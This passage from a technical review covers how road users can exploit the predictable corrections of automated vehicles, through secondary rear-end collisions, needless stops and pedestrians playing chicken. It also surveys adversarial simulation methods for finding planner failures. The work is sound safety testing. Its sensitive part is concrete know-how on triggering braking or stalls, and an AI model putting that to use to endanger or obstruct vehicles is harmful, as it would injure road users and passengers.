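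A recovery request to the language model typically took 4.2 s, during which the simulator was paused. A real car at 15 m/s would travel 63 m in that time. The developers acknowledge that their safety gains do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need a separate low-level safety control running throughout.

### Reacting to a change or preparing for it

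All four designs, and both layers on learned planners, are mainly reactive in the terminology of Zheng and colleagues. A reactive method deals with a change in the situation once the car has observed or reliably inferred it. A proactive method plans for several possible changes while it is still unclear which will happen, for example by preparing separate branches of a plan. The review compares them roughly as follows:

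| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Stays in a safe set or reaches a safe stop, if the model and limits hold | Safe along every modelled future, up to the end of the plan |
| Computation | Mostly in advance, with a quick check while driving | Mostly while driving |
| Hard to scale because of | The number of state variables | The number of possible futures |
| Typical weakness | Intervenes too late or too abruptly | Misses a future that is not in the plan |

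The filter can detect danger too late because safety depends on what the other driver is going to do, so a state can change from safe to unsafe without the car moving. In the lane change, the same 30 m gap was safe or unsafe under RSS depending on how hard the driver behind would brake. If a filter assumes hard braking and the driver brakes gently, no correction may work by the time the filter detects the mistake.

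Zheng and colleagues observe that designers mostly use reactive methods for faults in the car, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly use proactive ones for interactions with other road users. That division makes sense because a broken sensor does not react to the car's plan, so the car needs a quick, well-tested response. Another driver's intentions, however, may stay unclear until the car has no options left.

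The planner can combine the two approaches by requiring every future it considers to end in a precomputed safe set, just as Liniger and van Gool require every plan to end at a speed that suits the worst possible bend. The filter then takes over from a state in which it is known to work. Without that requirement, a plan can avoid collisions for its full three or four seconds but end in a state where even the hardest permitted braking would come too late to prevent one.

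## Checking whether the corrections can be exploited

Other road users can exploit a correction layer even when it works as designed. Its trigger depends on what they do, so anyone who knows the trigger can deliberately cause a known response, usually braking.

Consistent responses are easy for an adversary to learn. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in 84 variants of a scenario where a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane, and ran each variant three times. Autoware stopped in 56 variants and drove past in 28, with the same outcome in all three runs of each variant. Engineers want this repeatability because it makes faults easy to reproduce, but it would also let an adversary find the boundary between stopping and driving past in a few encounters.

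Someone who triggers a correction can cause a collision with a third party, leave the ego vehicle unable to proceed, or take its right of way at every encounter. These harms need separate checks because a change that reduces one can increase another.

### Secondary collisions

Suppose the ego vehicle and a follower are driving at 20 m/s, 20 m apart. Something ahead triggers a correction that brakes the ego vehicle to a stop. The follower begins braking 1.5 s later, at 6 m/s².

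| Ego vehicle's braking | Distance it needs to stop | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | Gap shrinks to 13.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | Gap shrinks to 6.5 m |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | Follower hits it at 5.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Follower hits it at 9 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Follower hits it at 13.7 m/s |

If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², the gap has shrunk to 11 m when the follower starts to brake, and the ego vehicle is already 12 m/s slower. The two collide 0.9 s later at a closing speed of about 14 m/s (49 km/h). The hardest braking that avoids contact is about 4.6 m/s², a little over half of the ego vehicle's maximum.

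If there is also a pedestrian in the road 30 m ahead, braking at 8 m/s² stops the ego vehicle 5 m short of the pedestrian but causes the crash behind. Limiting braking to 4.6 m/s² avoids that crash, but the ego vehicle then hits the pedestrian at 11 m/s. If the pedestrian is going to stay in the road, hard braking is clearly right, because the people behind have a car to protect them. If the pedestrian is feinting and steps back after a second, a full stop at 8 m/s² protects nobody and may injure the people behind. The correction layer has to start braking before it can distinguish the two cases.

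The ego vehicle doesn't have to brake to a stop, though. If it brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed, the follower comes within 6.7 m but doesn't hit it. In this example, the ego vehicle can brake fully for up to about 1.4 s without being hit, so a layer that rechecks the threat and releases the brakes promptly gives an adversary much less to exploit. With 43 m instead of 25 m in which to stop, the ego vehicle can also brake gently enough for this follower to avoid hitting it. But to choose gentler braking for this reason, the layer has to detect the follower, which it can't do with only a forward-facing radar.

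A correction that is safe towards one road user may therefore be unsafe towards another. Assigning fault also doesn't prevent harm. With the RSS parameters used earlier, the safe distance at 20 m/s is 40.4 m, so a car following at 20 m is to blame for the crash. Its driver or operator may be liable, but people in both cars can still be hurt, and the person who triggered the braking may have driven or walked away.

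Something similar has happened on real roads without any known adversary. In 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published a recall of 258 vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox because they could brake hard unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk (NHTSA, 2025). The regulator had opened its investigation after two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists (Reuters, *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*). Braking for someone closing in from behind is the same mistake as braking in the lane change. In the crosswalk case, Zoox acknowledged in its filing that the software may have "reacted overcautiously" (Claims Journal, *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*, 2025). Zoox fixed the problem with a software update before the recall, and the regulator closed the investigation in April 2025.

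### Attackers who stay out of the crash

Security researchers have looked for secondary collisions deliberately. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, simulate a line of cars on adaptive cruise control behind an attacker. Each car sets its acceleration from its distance to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds:

a = K₁ × (gap − desired gap) + K₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

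The attacker tries to make at least two of the other cars eventually come closer to each other than a set safety distance, while always staying further than that from the car directly behind it. The first car in the line can therefore respond correctly to the attacker and still be in the crash, because its braking creates an emergency for the car behind it.

In earlier versions of the study, the attacker could only brake or had to follow a fixed pattern such as stop-and-go. D4+ lets the attacker choose any throttle or brake command at each step, and the researchers report finding harmful manoeuvres that the patterns had missed. A designer who tests the correction layer against only a few scripted manoeuvres will probably miss them too.

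In an older study, *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) added the requirement that the attacker look innocent. They controlled one car near the ego vehicle in simulation and required it to obey signals, stay on the right side of the road, keep safe distances, avoid extreme commands and not crash. They ran 7,000 tests against two open-source systems, Autoware and openpilot, and found 341 safety violations (4.9%). In 57.8% of these the ego vehicle hit a third vehicle, in 8.5% a pedestrian or cyclist, and in 7% a static object. The rest caused no collision.

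These results show that an attacker can cause crashes without breaking the rules or being in the crash. They are less informative about planning. The researchers sorted the 341 violations into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres and traced 13 groups to blocked vision, 10 to errors in perception or prediction, and only 5 to the planner. In one prediction error, Autoware gave a stationary vehicle the forecast that belonged to the moving attacker. It therefore predicted that the stationary vehicle would drive off, and hit it. A better correction layer would not have helped if it had relied on the same forecast.

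When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, the attacks worked only about a quarter of the time. Changing one setting was enough to prevent at least one of the crashes. Its default value of zero had stopped Autoware from planning to slow down for certain obstacles. Both systems have changed since, so the 4.9% figure can't be used to estimate how vulnerable a current vehicle is.

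### Stops that nothing requires

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where a planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre because of ordinary objects that are in nobody's way. They call this semantic denial of service, after attacks that make a website unavailable without breaking into it.

It is hard to tell an unnecessary stop from a sensible one. Wan and colleagues defined "planning invariants", conditions under which normal driving practice gives no reason to abandon a manoeuvre. For example, a planner should not give up an empty lane because of objects entirely outside it. Their software then varied the positions and motions of objects within those conditions to find cases where the planner abandoned the manoeuvre anyway.

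It found nine flaws in three planners from Autoware and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Seven could cause a permanent stop, one could make the car give up lane changes it needed to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulation, the car waited on a clear road for about 30 minutes before the researchers ended the run. They also recorded a similar scene with real sensors on a human-driven car. When they fed the recording to the planner, it produced a stop decision for every frame.

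Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. Three came from safety buffers that were too wide, and five from cautious guesses about other people's intentions, such as treating a parked bicycle as traffic waiting its turn. A patch can correct a programming error, but narrowing a buffer may cause the collisions it was meant to prevent. Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed, since a slower car needs less room. That would help with roadside objects but not with misread intentions.

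*SafePlanner* (2026), a successor by Kim, Han and colleagues, is more encouraging about repairs. They tested Apollo's planner for collisions, immobility and failure to complete the trip. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 hazardous behaviours and traced them to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the resulting problems disappeared without apparent side effects. The other eleven remained unpatched, and the lack of apparent side effects does not prove that the planner is still safe with less caution.

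Excessive caution also persists in newer software. In the 2026 assessment, when Autoware stopped for the partly blocking vehicle, it did so in the most conservative distance zone in 165 of 168 runs. Corrections can still be weak when they matter. In another test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the vehicle reacted within 1.5 s in 82 of the 102 runs that ended in a collision, but in most collisions it braked at no more than 0.5 m/s².

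Attackers also do not need to put anything on the road. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a camouflage that makes a camera-based system misjudge how another vehicle is moving and brake hard or abandon an overtaking manoeuvre. Suppressing the stop may only replace it with another disruption. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), defences against false safety alerts replaced hard stops with waiting and repeated acknowledgements.

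Testers need a definition of a stall to count stalls separately from crashes. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) counts a stall when the vehicle comes to rest after covering less than half the distance that a human driver covered in the same situation. It exempts stops where the human also stopped, the vehicle is waiting at a stop line, or another road user blocks the path. These exemptions don't apply if the vehicle has come to rest past the stop line, on a crosswalk or in the middle of an intersection. The definition agreed with manual inspection in 47 of 48 events. It suits the flaws that Wan and colleagues found, but on an ordinary stretch of road it would exclude stops caused by a person standing in front of the car. A test for deliberate obstruction has to count those stops too and measure how long they last.

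### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two players head for the same spot, and each would rather go first but would much rather give way than crash. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing without signals are in this position. Suppose that waiting costs either of them 5 s and that a collision is as bad for each as losing *C* seconds. (The numbers are illustrative.) The payoffs, pedestrian first, are:

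| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, −5 | −C, −C |

Suppose the car keeps going with probability *p* when a pedestrian steps out, and the pedestrian counts being hit as a loss of *C* seconds. The pedestrian loses *pC* seconds on average by stepping out and 5 by waiting, so stepping out is better whenever *p* is less than 5/*C*. If *C* is a million seconds, or about 12 days, the threshold is one in 200,000. An impatient or distracted human driver is easily more likely than that to keep going. A car that always yields has *p* = 0, so a pedestrian who trusts its sensors and brakes always does better by going first.

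*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) lets the pedestrian move first and the car respond. With the payoffs above, once the pedestrian is in the road, the car loses 5 s if it brakes and *C* seconds if it doesn't, so it brakes, and the pedestrian can count on that. Committing first therefore helps against an opponent who wants to avoid a crash, whereas in the left-right game it hurt because the opponent wanted one.

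*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies this argument to automated cars. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, his model suggests that pedestrians could act with impunity because such cars are risk-averse by design, and that the resulting delays in cities might put people off buying them. He also sees a possible benefit, since this could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, notes that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions, which also gives them a strong reason to make their cars stop.

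Drivers, like pedestrians, can exploit this caution. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers "bullied" the companies' automated cars. A Waymo car, for instance, struggled to pull away from stop signs because other drivers kept going ahead of it.

### A car that sometimes keeps going

The sequential chicken model, which Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, spreads the encounter over many small decisions. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe it as follows. The car is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian *x* squares. At each turn, both choose at the same moment to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). The value of a position is the value, under equilibrium play, of the two-by-two game whose outcomes are the four possible next positions:

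v(y, x) = equilibrium value of the game with outcomes v(y − a, x − b), where a and b are each 1 or 2.

The recursion ends when one player has passed or when both are at the crossing point, in which case each receives a fixed penalty in seconds. In the solution, both players choose at random, and each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to. As soon as only one slows down, the contest is over and the other goes first. A car that follows this strategy usually yields, but a pedestrian can't rely on it.

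Soni and Fox tested this with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each made 20 crossings. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested positions, and their chance of yielding rose with proximity, much as the model predicts. The near-even split means little by itself, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests evenly matched.

The conditions were also far from those on a street. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the participants had to take tiny steps, and they knew that a person on board could stop it. The penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 s, whereas the penalty for a real collision should be millions of seconds. Soni and Fox think that some of this may reflect the discomfort of a near miss rather than fear of injury. The operator acted as the experiment's correction layer, and some participants exploited this. They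 caused three emergency stops and explained afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator.

With real cars, the strategy would mostly harm people it was not meant to deter. Suppose a fleet kept going with the threshold probability of one in 200,000, without a last-moment brake. Among a million pedestrians who stepped out anyway, it would hit five, mostly people who were not weighing the risk, such as children or people who had not seen the car. Nobody could learn such a small probability from experience, so the deterrent would depend on the company's reputation for occasionally not stopping.

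In a milder version, the car threatens only discomfort, by creeping closer than people like. Because this penalty is smaller, the car has to impose it more often. If a close approach feels as bad as a 10 s delay, the car must creep forward in more than half of its encounters to outweigh a 5 s wait. If it feels only as bad as the 3 s delay from the experiment, even creeping forward every time would not be enough.

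### Law, cameras and customs

Other replies to the chicken argument change what the pedestrian gains from stepping out, instead of making the car less predictable. One is a fine, which should work even if it is rarely imposed. A 5 s wait costs someone who values their time at €20 an hour about 3 cents, so a one in 3,000 chance of a €100 fine should deter them. But a fine only works where the pedestrian has no right to go first, and Millard-Ball's analysis concentrates on crosswalks, where the pedestrian often has that right.

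An automated car films everyone around it, which makes enforcement easier. Filming should work best against people who return to the same street every day, and worst against those who are angry, drunk or masked.

Social customs may also restrain people. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that walking and driving are social interactions whose rules residents learn from each other. It is unclear whether people will follow those rules around a driverless car, and the incidents below give reason to doubt it.

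Pedestrians also have to know which cars will yield. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people who can't tell automated cars from others may wait to be sure that a car has seen them. In the simple game, if human drivers fail to yield 1% of the time and a collision is equivalent to losing a million seconds, stepping out in front of an unidentified car isn't worthwhile until 99.95% of cars are automated. This protection disappears if people can recognise automated cars, and a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is easy to recognise.

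### Robotaxis held in place

People do hold robotaxis in place. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo with three passengers inside, punched its windows and threatened to kill them. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* reports that Waymo's support staff refused to direct the car away while someone was standing near it. The attack lasted about six minutes, until bystanders cheering the man on distracted him and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. A police report supported the passengers' account. Waymo's spokesperson called the incident very unfortunate but a "rare occurrence".

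SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes another case, in which five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors. The passenger felt safer than he would have with a human driver, partly because the car was filming and partly because a driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his valuables. The article also mentions that people vandalised and burned Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (July 2026) reports another attack with a passenger inside. It also reports that San Francisco's mayor had contacted the state about Waymos that made the holiday traffic worse, which is a separate problem from people obstructing the cars.

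These incidents show that one person on foot can immobilise a robotaxi by exploiting its most predictable correction. We can't judge from a handful of reports how often this happens, or test Waymo's claim that it is rare, because newspapers cover the dramatic cases. The incidents are also poor evidence about collisions. In the January attack the car stayed still, and the danger to its passengers came from the man outside.

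Crash statistics can miss exploitation. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, while Waymo's own data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. These findings can both be true, because a fleet's crash rate mostly reflects encounters with people who are not trying to exploit it and doesn't count the minutes a car spends trapped.

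Waymo could make its cars harder to trap by letting them edge past someone deliberately standing in the way. SFist reports that the cars already drive somewhat more assertively than before, though they remain very cautious when pedestrians are near a crosswalk. But an attacker, a confused pedestrian and a bystander trying to help may all be standing in the same place, and a car that pushes past the attacker could injure either of the others.

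## Searching for failures with adversarial agents

The people who trapped robotaxis found that weakness on real streets. Developers can look for such weaknesses earlier, in simulation. A search algorithm varies the motion of other road users over many runs and keeps the versions that come closest to causing a failure.

### Why the test must be closed-loop

An open-loop test can't reveal an exploitable correction, because the ego vehicle never makes corrections. To allow for interaction, *NuPlan* also has two closed-loop tasks, one with replayed traffic and one with reactive traffic.

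Two years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on all three tasks. These are some of their results on 1,118 scenarios, with scores out of 100:

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
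| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |

Across these six planners, the correlation between the open-loop score and either closed-loop score is about −0.9. PDM-Open has the best open-loop score even though it receives no information about other road users. Its only inputs, its route and its own recent motion, are enough to predict roughly where a human driver will be over the next eight seconds. When it controls the car, small errors can add up until the car leaves the road. The open-loop score also penalises a planner for choosing a different lane from the human driver, even if that lane is just as safe.

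A planner can do well on both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but the way Dauner and colleagues achieved this gives more reason to doubt the open-loop score. Their PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and changes only the later part to look more human. This doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84. The closed-loop scores stayed the same because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds.

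PDM-Closed resembles an open-loop planner with bounded corrections. It forecasts that all other road users will keep a constant velocity, scores 15 candidate trajectories against those forecasts, and brakes hard if it predicts a collision within two seconds. Its high scores show that this design works well in traffic that follows a recording or brakes to accommodate it, but those simulations included no road users trying to exploit it.

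Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap from the attacker's side in *KG-ASG*. They compared eight ways of generating hostile traffic, first against an ego vehicle that replayed its recorded path and then against one driven by a learned policy. All eight methods succeeded less often against the learned policy. CAT dropped from 91% to 30% and SEAL from 64% to 31%, so CAT's large lead disappeared once the ego vehicle could react. Wang and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier publications with similar set-ups, so small differences mean little. The results support the case for closed-loop testing, but they measure attack success rather than planner scores, so they don't confirm the negative correlation that Dauner and colleagues found.

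### Two opposite errors of replayed traffic

Closed-loop tests with replayed traffic produce false failures. Suppose a recorded car drove at 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. The ego vehicle takes the first car's place and drives at 13 m/s. After 7.5 s the replayed car behind runs into it, although a real driver would have eased off the accelerator.

They also produce false passes, because a recorded driver never exploits the ego vehicle's actions. The car behind in the lane change may have held its speed in the recording only because nobody was moving in front of it. Hiding possible collisions doesn't cancel out the error of adding ones that wouldn't happen, because the collisions are different.

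Reactive traffic mostly fixes the false failures, but it can make the false passes worse because the reactive cars tend to make room. It also introduces its own errors. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human driver's path and scored it like a planner, it got 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 in reactive traffic, probably because the simulated cars' movements no longer fitted what the human had done.

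### The procedure

A test with adversarial agents has eight steps:

1. **Fix the system.** Freeze the planner, the correction layer and all their settings, and include their computing time. A simulator that pauses while the planner thinks hides the delay that an adversary would use.
2. **Choose the simulator.** It has to model whatever the corrections depend on, such as tyre grip, the build-up of brake pressure and sensor delay. NuPlan gives the planner perfect detections, so it can't reveal a correction that fails because the car saw something late.
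3. **Choose the adversaries.** Start with one, then add a second to test the assumption that only one road user is hostile. Decide how everyone else moves.
4. **Bound their motion.** Use the limits that the safety argument assumes, then repeat the search with physical limits.
5. **Define failure in advance.** Include stalls and collisions between third parties as well as collisions with the ego vehicle.
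6. **Search.** Run the scenario, score it, change the adversary's motion, and repeat.
7. **Replay each failure.** Run it again unchanged, then with small random errors in the adversary's motion. A failure that needs perfect timing matters less than one that survives these errors.
8. **Reduce it.** Remove vehicles one at a time, shorten the scenario and make the adversary's motion gentler, keeping each change if the failure still occurs.

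The fourth step is harder than it looks, because recorded motion can be physically impossible. In *AdvDO* (2022), Cao, Xiao and colleagues point out that the largest acceleration in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The dataset gives positions every half second, and the usual estimate of acceleration from three successive positions is

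a = (x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀)/0.5².

An error of 1 m in the middle position changes this acceleration estimate by 8 m/s². Cao and colleagues therefore fit a smooth, drivable path through the recorded points. Their adversary then chooses accelerations and curvatures, and a model of the car converts these into positions.

When Wang and colleagues required generated vehicles to obey only traffic rules, the acceleration violation rate was 89.8%. Adding physical limits cut this to 13.0%, while the attack success rate hardly changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. The attacks therefore didn't depend on physically impossible driving. But 13% is high for limits that the method treats as absolute, so a tester should check every reported failure against them again.

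### One objective, followed through a cut-in

A search needs a score that rewards getting close to a collision and penalises behaviour that nobody would show. Suppose a car merges *g* metres ahead of the ego vehicle, with both at 20 m/s, and then brakes at *w* m/s² until it stops. A simple score is

S(g, w) = −D(g, w) − λ × [((g − 25)/8)² + (w/2)²].

D is the collision term. It is the smallest gap between the two cars, in metres, or zero if they collide. The part in square brackets is the realism term. It assumes that ordinary merges leave 25 m on average with a standard deviation of 8 m, and that braking afterwards has a standard deviation of 2 m/s². λ sets how much realism counts and is 1 here. (All the figures are illustrative.)

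In the first case, the ego vehicle replays a recording in which it holds 20 m/s for five seconds. In the best attack, the adversary merges about 22.5 m ahead and brakes at 1.8 m/s². Although this is ordinary driving, it ends in a collision, and the attack scores −0.9.

Now let the ego vehicle react with a correction layer that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 1 s. The same attack becomes harmless, and the search has to look elsewhere:

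| Merge gap | Braking | Smallest gap | Realism penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0 m/s² | 25 m | 0 | −25.0 |
| 22.5 m | 1.8 m/s² | 21.2 m | 0.9 | −22.1 |
| 14 m | 4 m/s² | 8 m | 5.9 | −13.9 |
| 14 m | 5.1 m/s² | 0 m | 8.4 | −8.4 |
| 14 m | 8 m/s² | 0 m | 17.9 | −17.9 |
| 0.6 m | 1.1 m/s² | 0 m | 9.6 | −9.6 |

In the highest-scoring attack, the adversarial agent now merges 14 m ahead and brakes at 5.1 m/s², just hard enough to cause a collision. Braking at 8 m/s² would cause a more severe collision but scores lower because it is less realistic.

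In the last row, a car merges less than a metre ahead and barely brakes, which also causes a collision, but one that no planner could reasonably prevent. If the assumed standard deviation of merge gaps were 10 m instead of 8 m, this attack would score −6.3, higher than every braking attack. The search would then report a useless failure first because of one badly chosen number in the realism term. Even with the original 8 m, a search that only makes small improvements could get stuck on this attack, since every small change to the merge lowers the score.

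### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a sequence of decisions. At each step the algorithm chooses the adversary's next action *w*ₜ and receives a reward of

- log p(wₜ | xₜ) for each action, where p is the action's probability in ordinary traffic
- an extra −M − D at the end if no failure has occurred, where M is a large constant and D is the smallest gap

For a run that ends in a failure, the rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. The run with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely failure, provided that M is large enough for any failure to score higher than a run without one.

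Monte Carlo tree search, a common algorithm, builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates each to the end, and returns more often to branches that scored well, while still trying rarely tested ones. It can be used without knowing how the planner works. In the earlier example of 20 random pushes, a tree search could find the worst sequence much sooner than random testing, because how far the car strayed in each run guides the search even if nothing failed.

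Searching for the most likely failure is sensible for sensor noise or careless drivers, but less so for a hostile driver, who doesn't choose actions at the rate they occur in ordinary traffic. For a hostile driver, a tester can give every action within the adversary's limits the same probability. All failures of the same length then score equally, and the algorithm searches for any failure within those limits.

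### Optimising recorded traffic

AdvSim (2021) and STRIVE (2022) begin with real traffic and change it until the planner fails. AdvSim alters the motion of selected vehicles to cause collisions or uncomfortable driving. It runs the planner, scores the result and tries another change, without access to the planner's internals. These vehicles have to follow paths that a car could drive.

STRIVE first trains a model on recorded traffic to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into the motion of every vehicle in the scene. STRIVE then searches for codes that produce near-collisions. The realism term comes from the recorded traffic, because a model trained on it should turn likely codes into plausible driving.

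Developers of competing methods have criticized both AdvSim and STRIVE. Cao and colleagues call AdvSim's search slow and unreliable, and report that STRIVE can produce unlikely scenes, such as cars on the wrong side of the road. Pal, Kumar and colleagues object in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) that STRIVE gives the tester little control and generates scenarios open-loop.

Cao and colleagues also raise the more general problem that almost all driving datasets contain only safe traffic. A model trained on them will assign a low probability to hostile driving, so a strong realism term can remove the behaviour that the test is meant to find.

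### Choosing from a fixed list of trajectories

Generating a few dozen plausible trajectories and picking the most dangerous takes less computation. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on a platform for testing end-to-end systems, which turn camera images directly into driving decisions. The platform converts the simulated traffic into realistic camera images, so the systems can drive in it as they would on the road.

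Each test has two runs. In the first, the system drives among replayed traffic and the platform records its path. A prediction model then gives 32 possible trajectories for the adversary, and the platform scores each against the recorded path:

score = p × c^(w_c) × e^(−w_j J), with c = γ^(t_c − 1).

Here *p* is the trajectory's probability according to the prediction model, t_c is the time step of the first collision, γ is a number below 1, and *J* measures how jerky the motion is. w_c and w_j are the weights on the collision and smoothness terms. In the second run, the adversary drives the highest-scoring trajectory while the ego vehicle is free to react.

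The logarithm of this score has the same structure as the one for the cut-in, with a collision term and two realism terms. But the score favours early collisions. With γ = 0.95 and w_c = 1, a collision at step 10 scores 2.8 times as much as an equally plausible one at step 30. The search therefore tends to pick attacks that leave little time for a correction.

Across 500 recorded driving segments, the adversary cut the share that UniAD completed from 87% to 40%, and the share that VAD completed from 81% to 41%. Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to the adversarial traffic rather than the images. The systems also drove on generated images in the calmer runs, so the images can't explain the whole drop, but they may have made it larger. On a standard measure of detection accuracy, UniAD scored 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on generated ones, and a system that detects other cars poorly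 will struggle more when one of them does something unexpected. The simulation loop also updated the driving system only twice a second.

The adversary in KG-ASG also picks from 32 trajectories, but a language model trained on types of collision first selects the kind of conflict, the main adversary and up to two supporting vehicles. Only the main adversary may hit the ego vehicle. When Wang and colleagues used three adversaries without the language model or this rule, 43.6% of the scenarios involved several collisions, which made it hard to tell what had gone wrong.

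If the ego vehicle escapes, KG-ASG uses the path it actually drove to plan another attempt. These are the success rates over 500 scenarios, with the replayed ego vehicle for comparison:

| What drove the ego vehicle | First attempt | After up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed path | 92.6% | not applicable |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| "Cruise" controller | 44.6% | 51.8% |
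| "Expert" controller | 39.0% | 53.0% |

In the first attempts, the Expert controller looks clearly safer than the Intelligent Driver Model, but after the retries the difference is within the margin of error. A single attack mostly measured how well each controller handled that attack, while a persistent adversary caused failures in all three at similar rates. These figures don't show how many of the collisions a careful driver could have avoided.

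### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

In the methods above that choose complete trajectories, the adversary can't change its mind during a run. With reinforcement learning, the tester trains a policy μ that picks an action in every state, so the adversary can respond to the ego vehicle's corrections as they happen. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, wₜ)],

where the reward *r* is high for a collision and negative for implausible motion. The algorithm lets the adversary drive many times and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

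Freezing the planner leaves only the adversary to optimize, so a perfectly trained adversary would be the best possible reply to that planner. Training usually falls short of this, so a weak adversary may be the result of a strong planner or just poor training. The collision rate it achieves is only a lower bound on the rate the best adversary could achieve. Geng and colleagues add that the scenes used in training often limit where such adversaries work. Training also takes substantial resources, and the tester may have to repeat it after any change to the correction layer.

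### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Pal and colleagues trained one on the joint motion of vehicles in the nuPlan recordings. It can drive the ego vehicle, and it can also generate an adversary if the tester nudges each step towards dangerous behaviour. In principle, the guided model draws trajectories *x* with probability

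p(x) ∝ q(x) × e^(−βE(x)),

where q(x) is the probability of the trajectory in ordinary traffic, E(x) is low for the behaviour that the tester wants, and β sets the strength of the guidance. Taking logarithms again gives a realism term, log q(x), and a danger term, −βE(x).

For a cut-in, E is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane, so lowering E makes the adversary merge. For braking, E penalises the adversary for travelling further than a chosen braking profile allows. Pal and colleagues combine the two by switching from one to the other at a set distance.

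Their term for general collisions aims the adversary at where the ego vehicle will be slightly later, which leaves the planner some time to react. Aiming at the ego vehicle's current position tends to cause abrupt crashes that nobody could avoid. Geng and colleagues' score favors early collisions, which tends to leave the planner less time to react.

The model generates new trajectories throughout the simulation, so the adversary adapts to the ego vehicle. Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists replay the recording. Pal and colleagues tested two diffusion planners on 25 scenes with a combined cut-in and braking attack:

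| | Standard planner | Planner with new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score without adversary | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| nuPlan score with adversary | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| At-fault collisions without adversary | 4% | 4% |
| At-fault collisions with adversary | 23% | 26% |

The new architecture did better in ordinary traffic but worse under attack. The difference in collisions is less than one scene, so only the difference in scores carries much weight. Pal and colleagues also chose the scenes by hand, which they concede may have biased the selection.

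In the cut-in and braking examples that were examined closely, both planners relied on braking and never tried to steer around the adversary. Both struggled at intersections, where braking alone couldn't resolve the conflict. An adversary that learned the planners relied on braking would only have to counter that one response.

### Guided fuzzing of a complete system

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to make it fail. Kim and colleagues used it for the tests of Apollo described earlier. They first read Apollo's planning code, which divides driving into situations such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. They found 80 possible transitions between situations and could test 30 of them.

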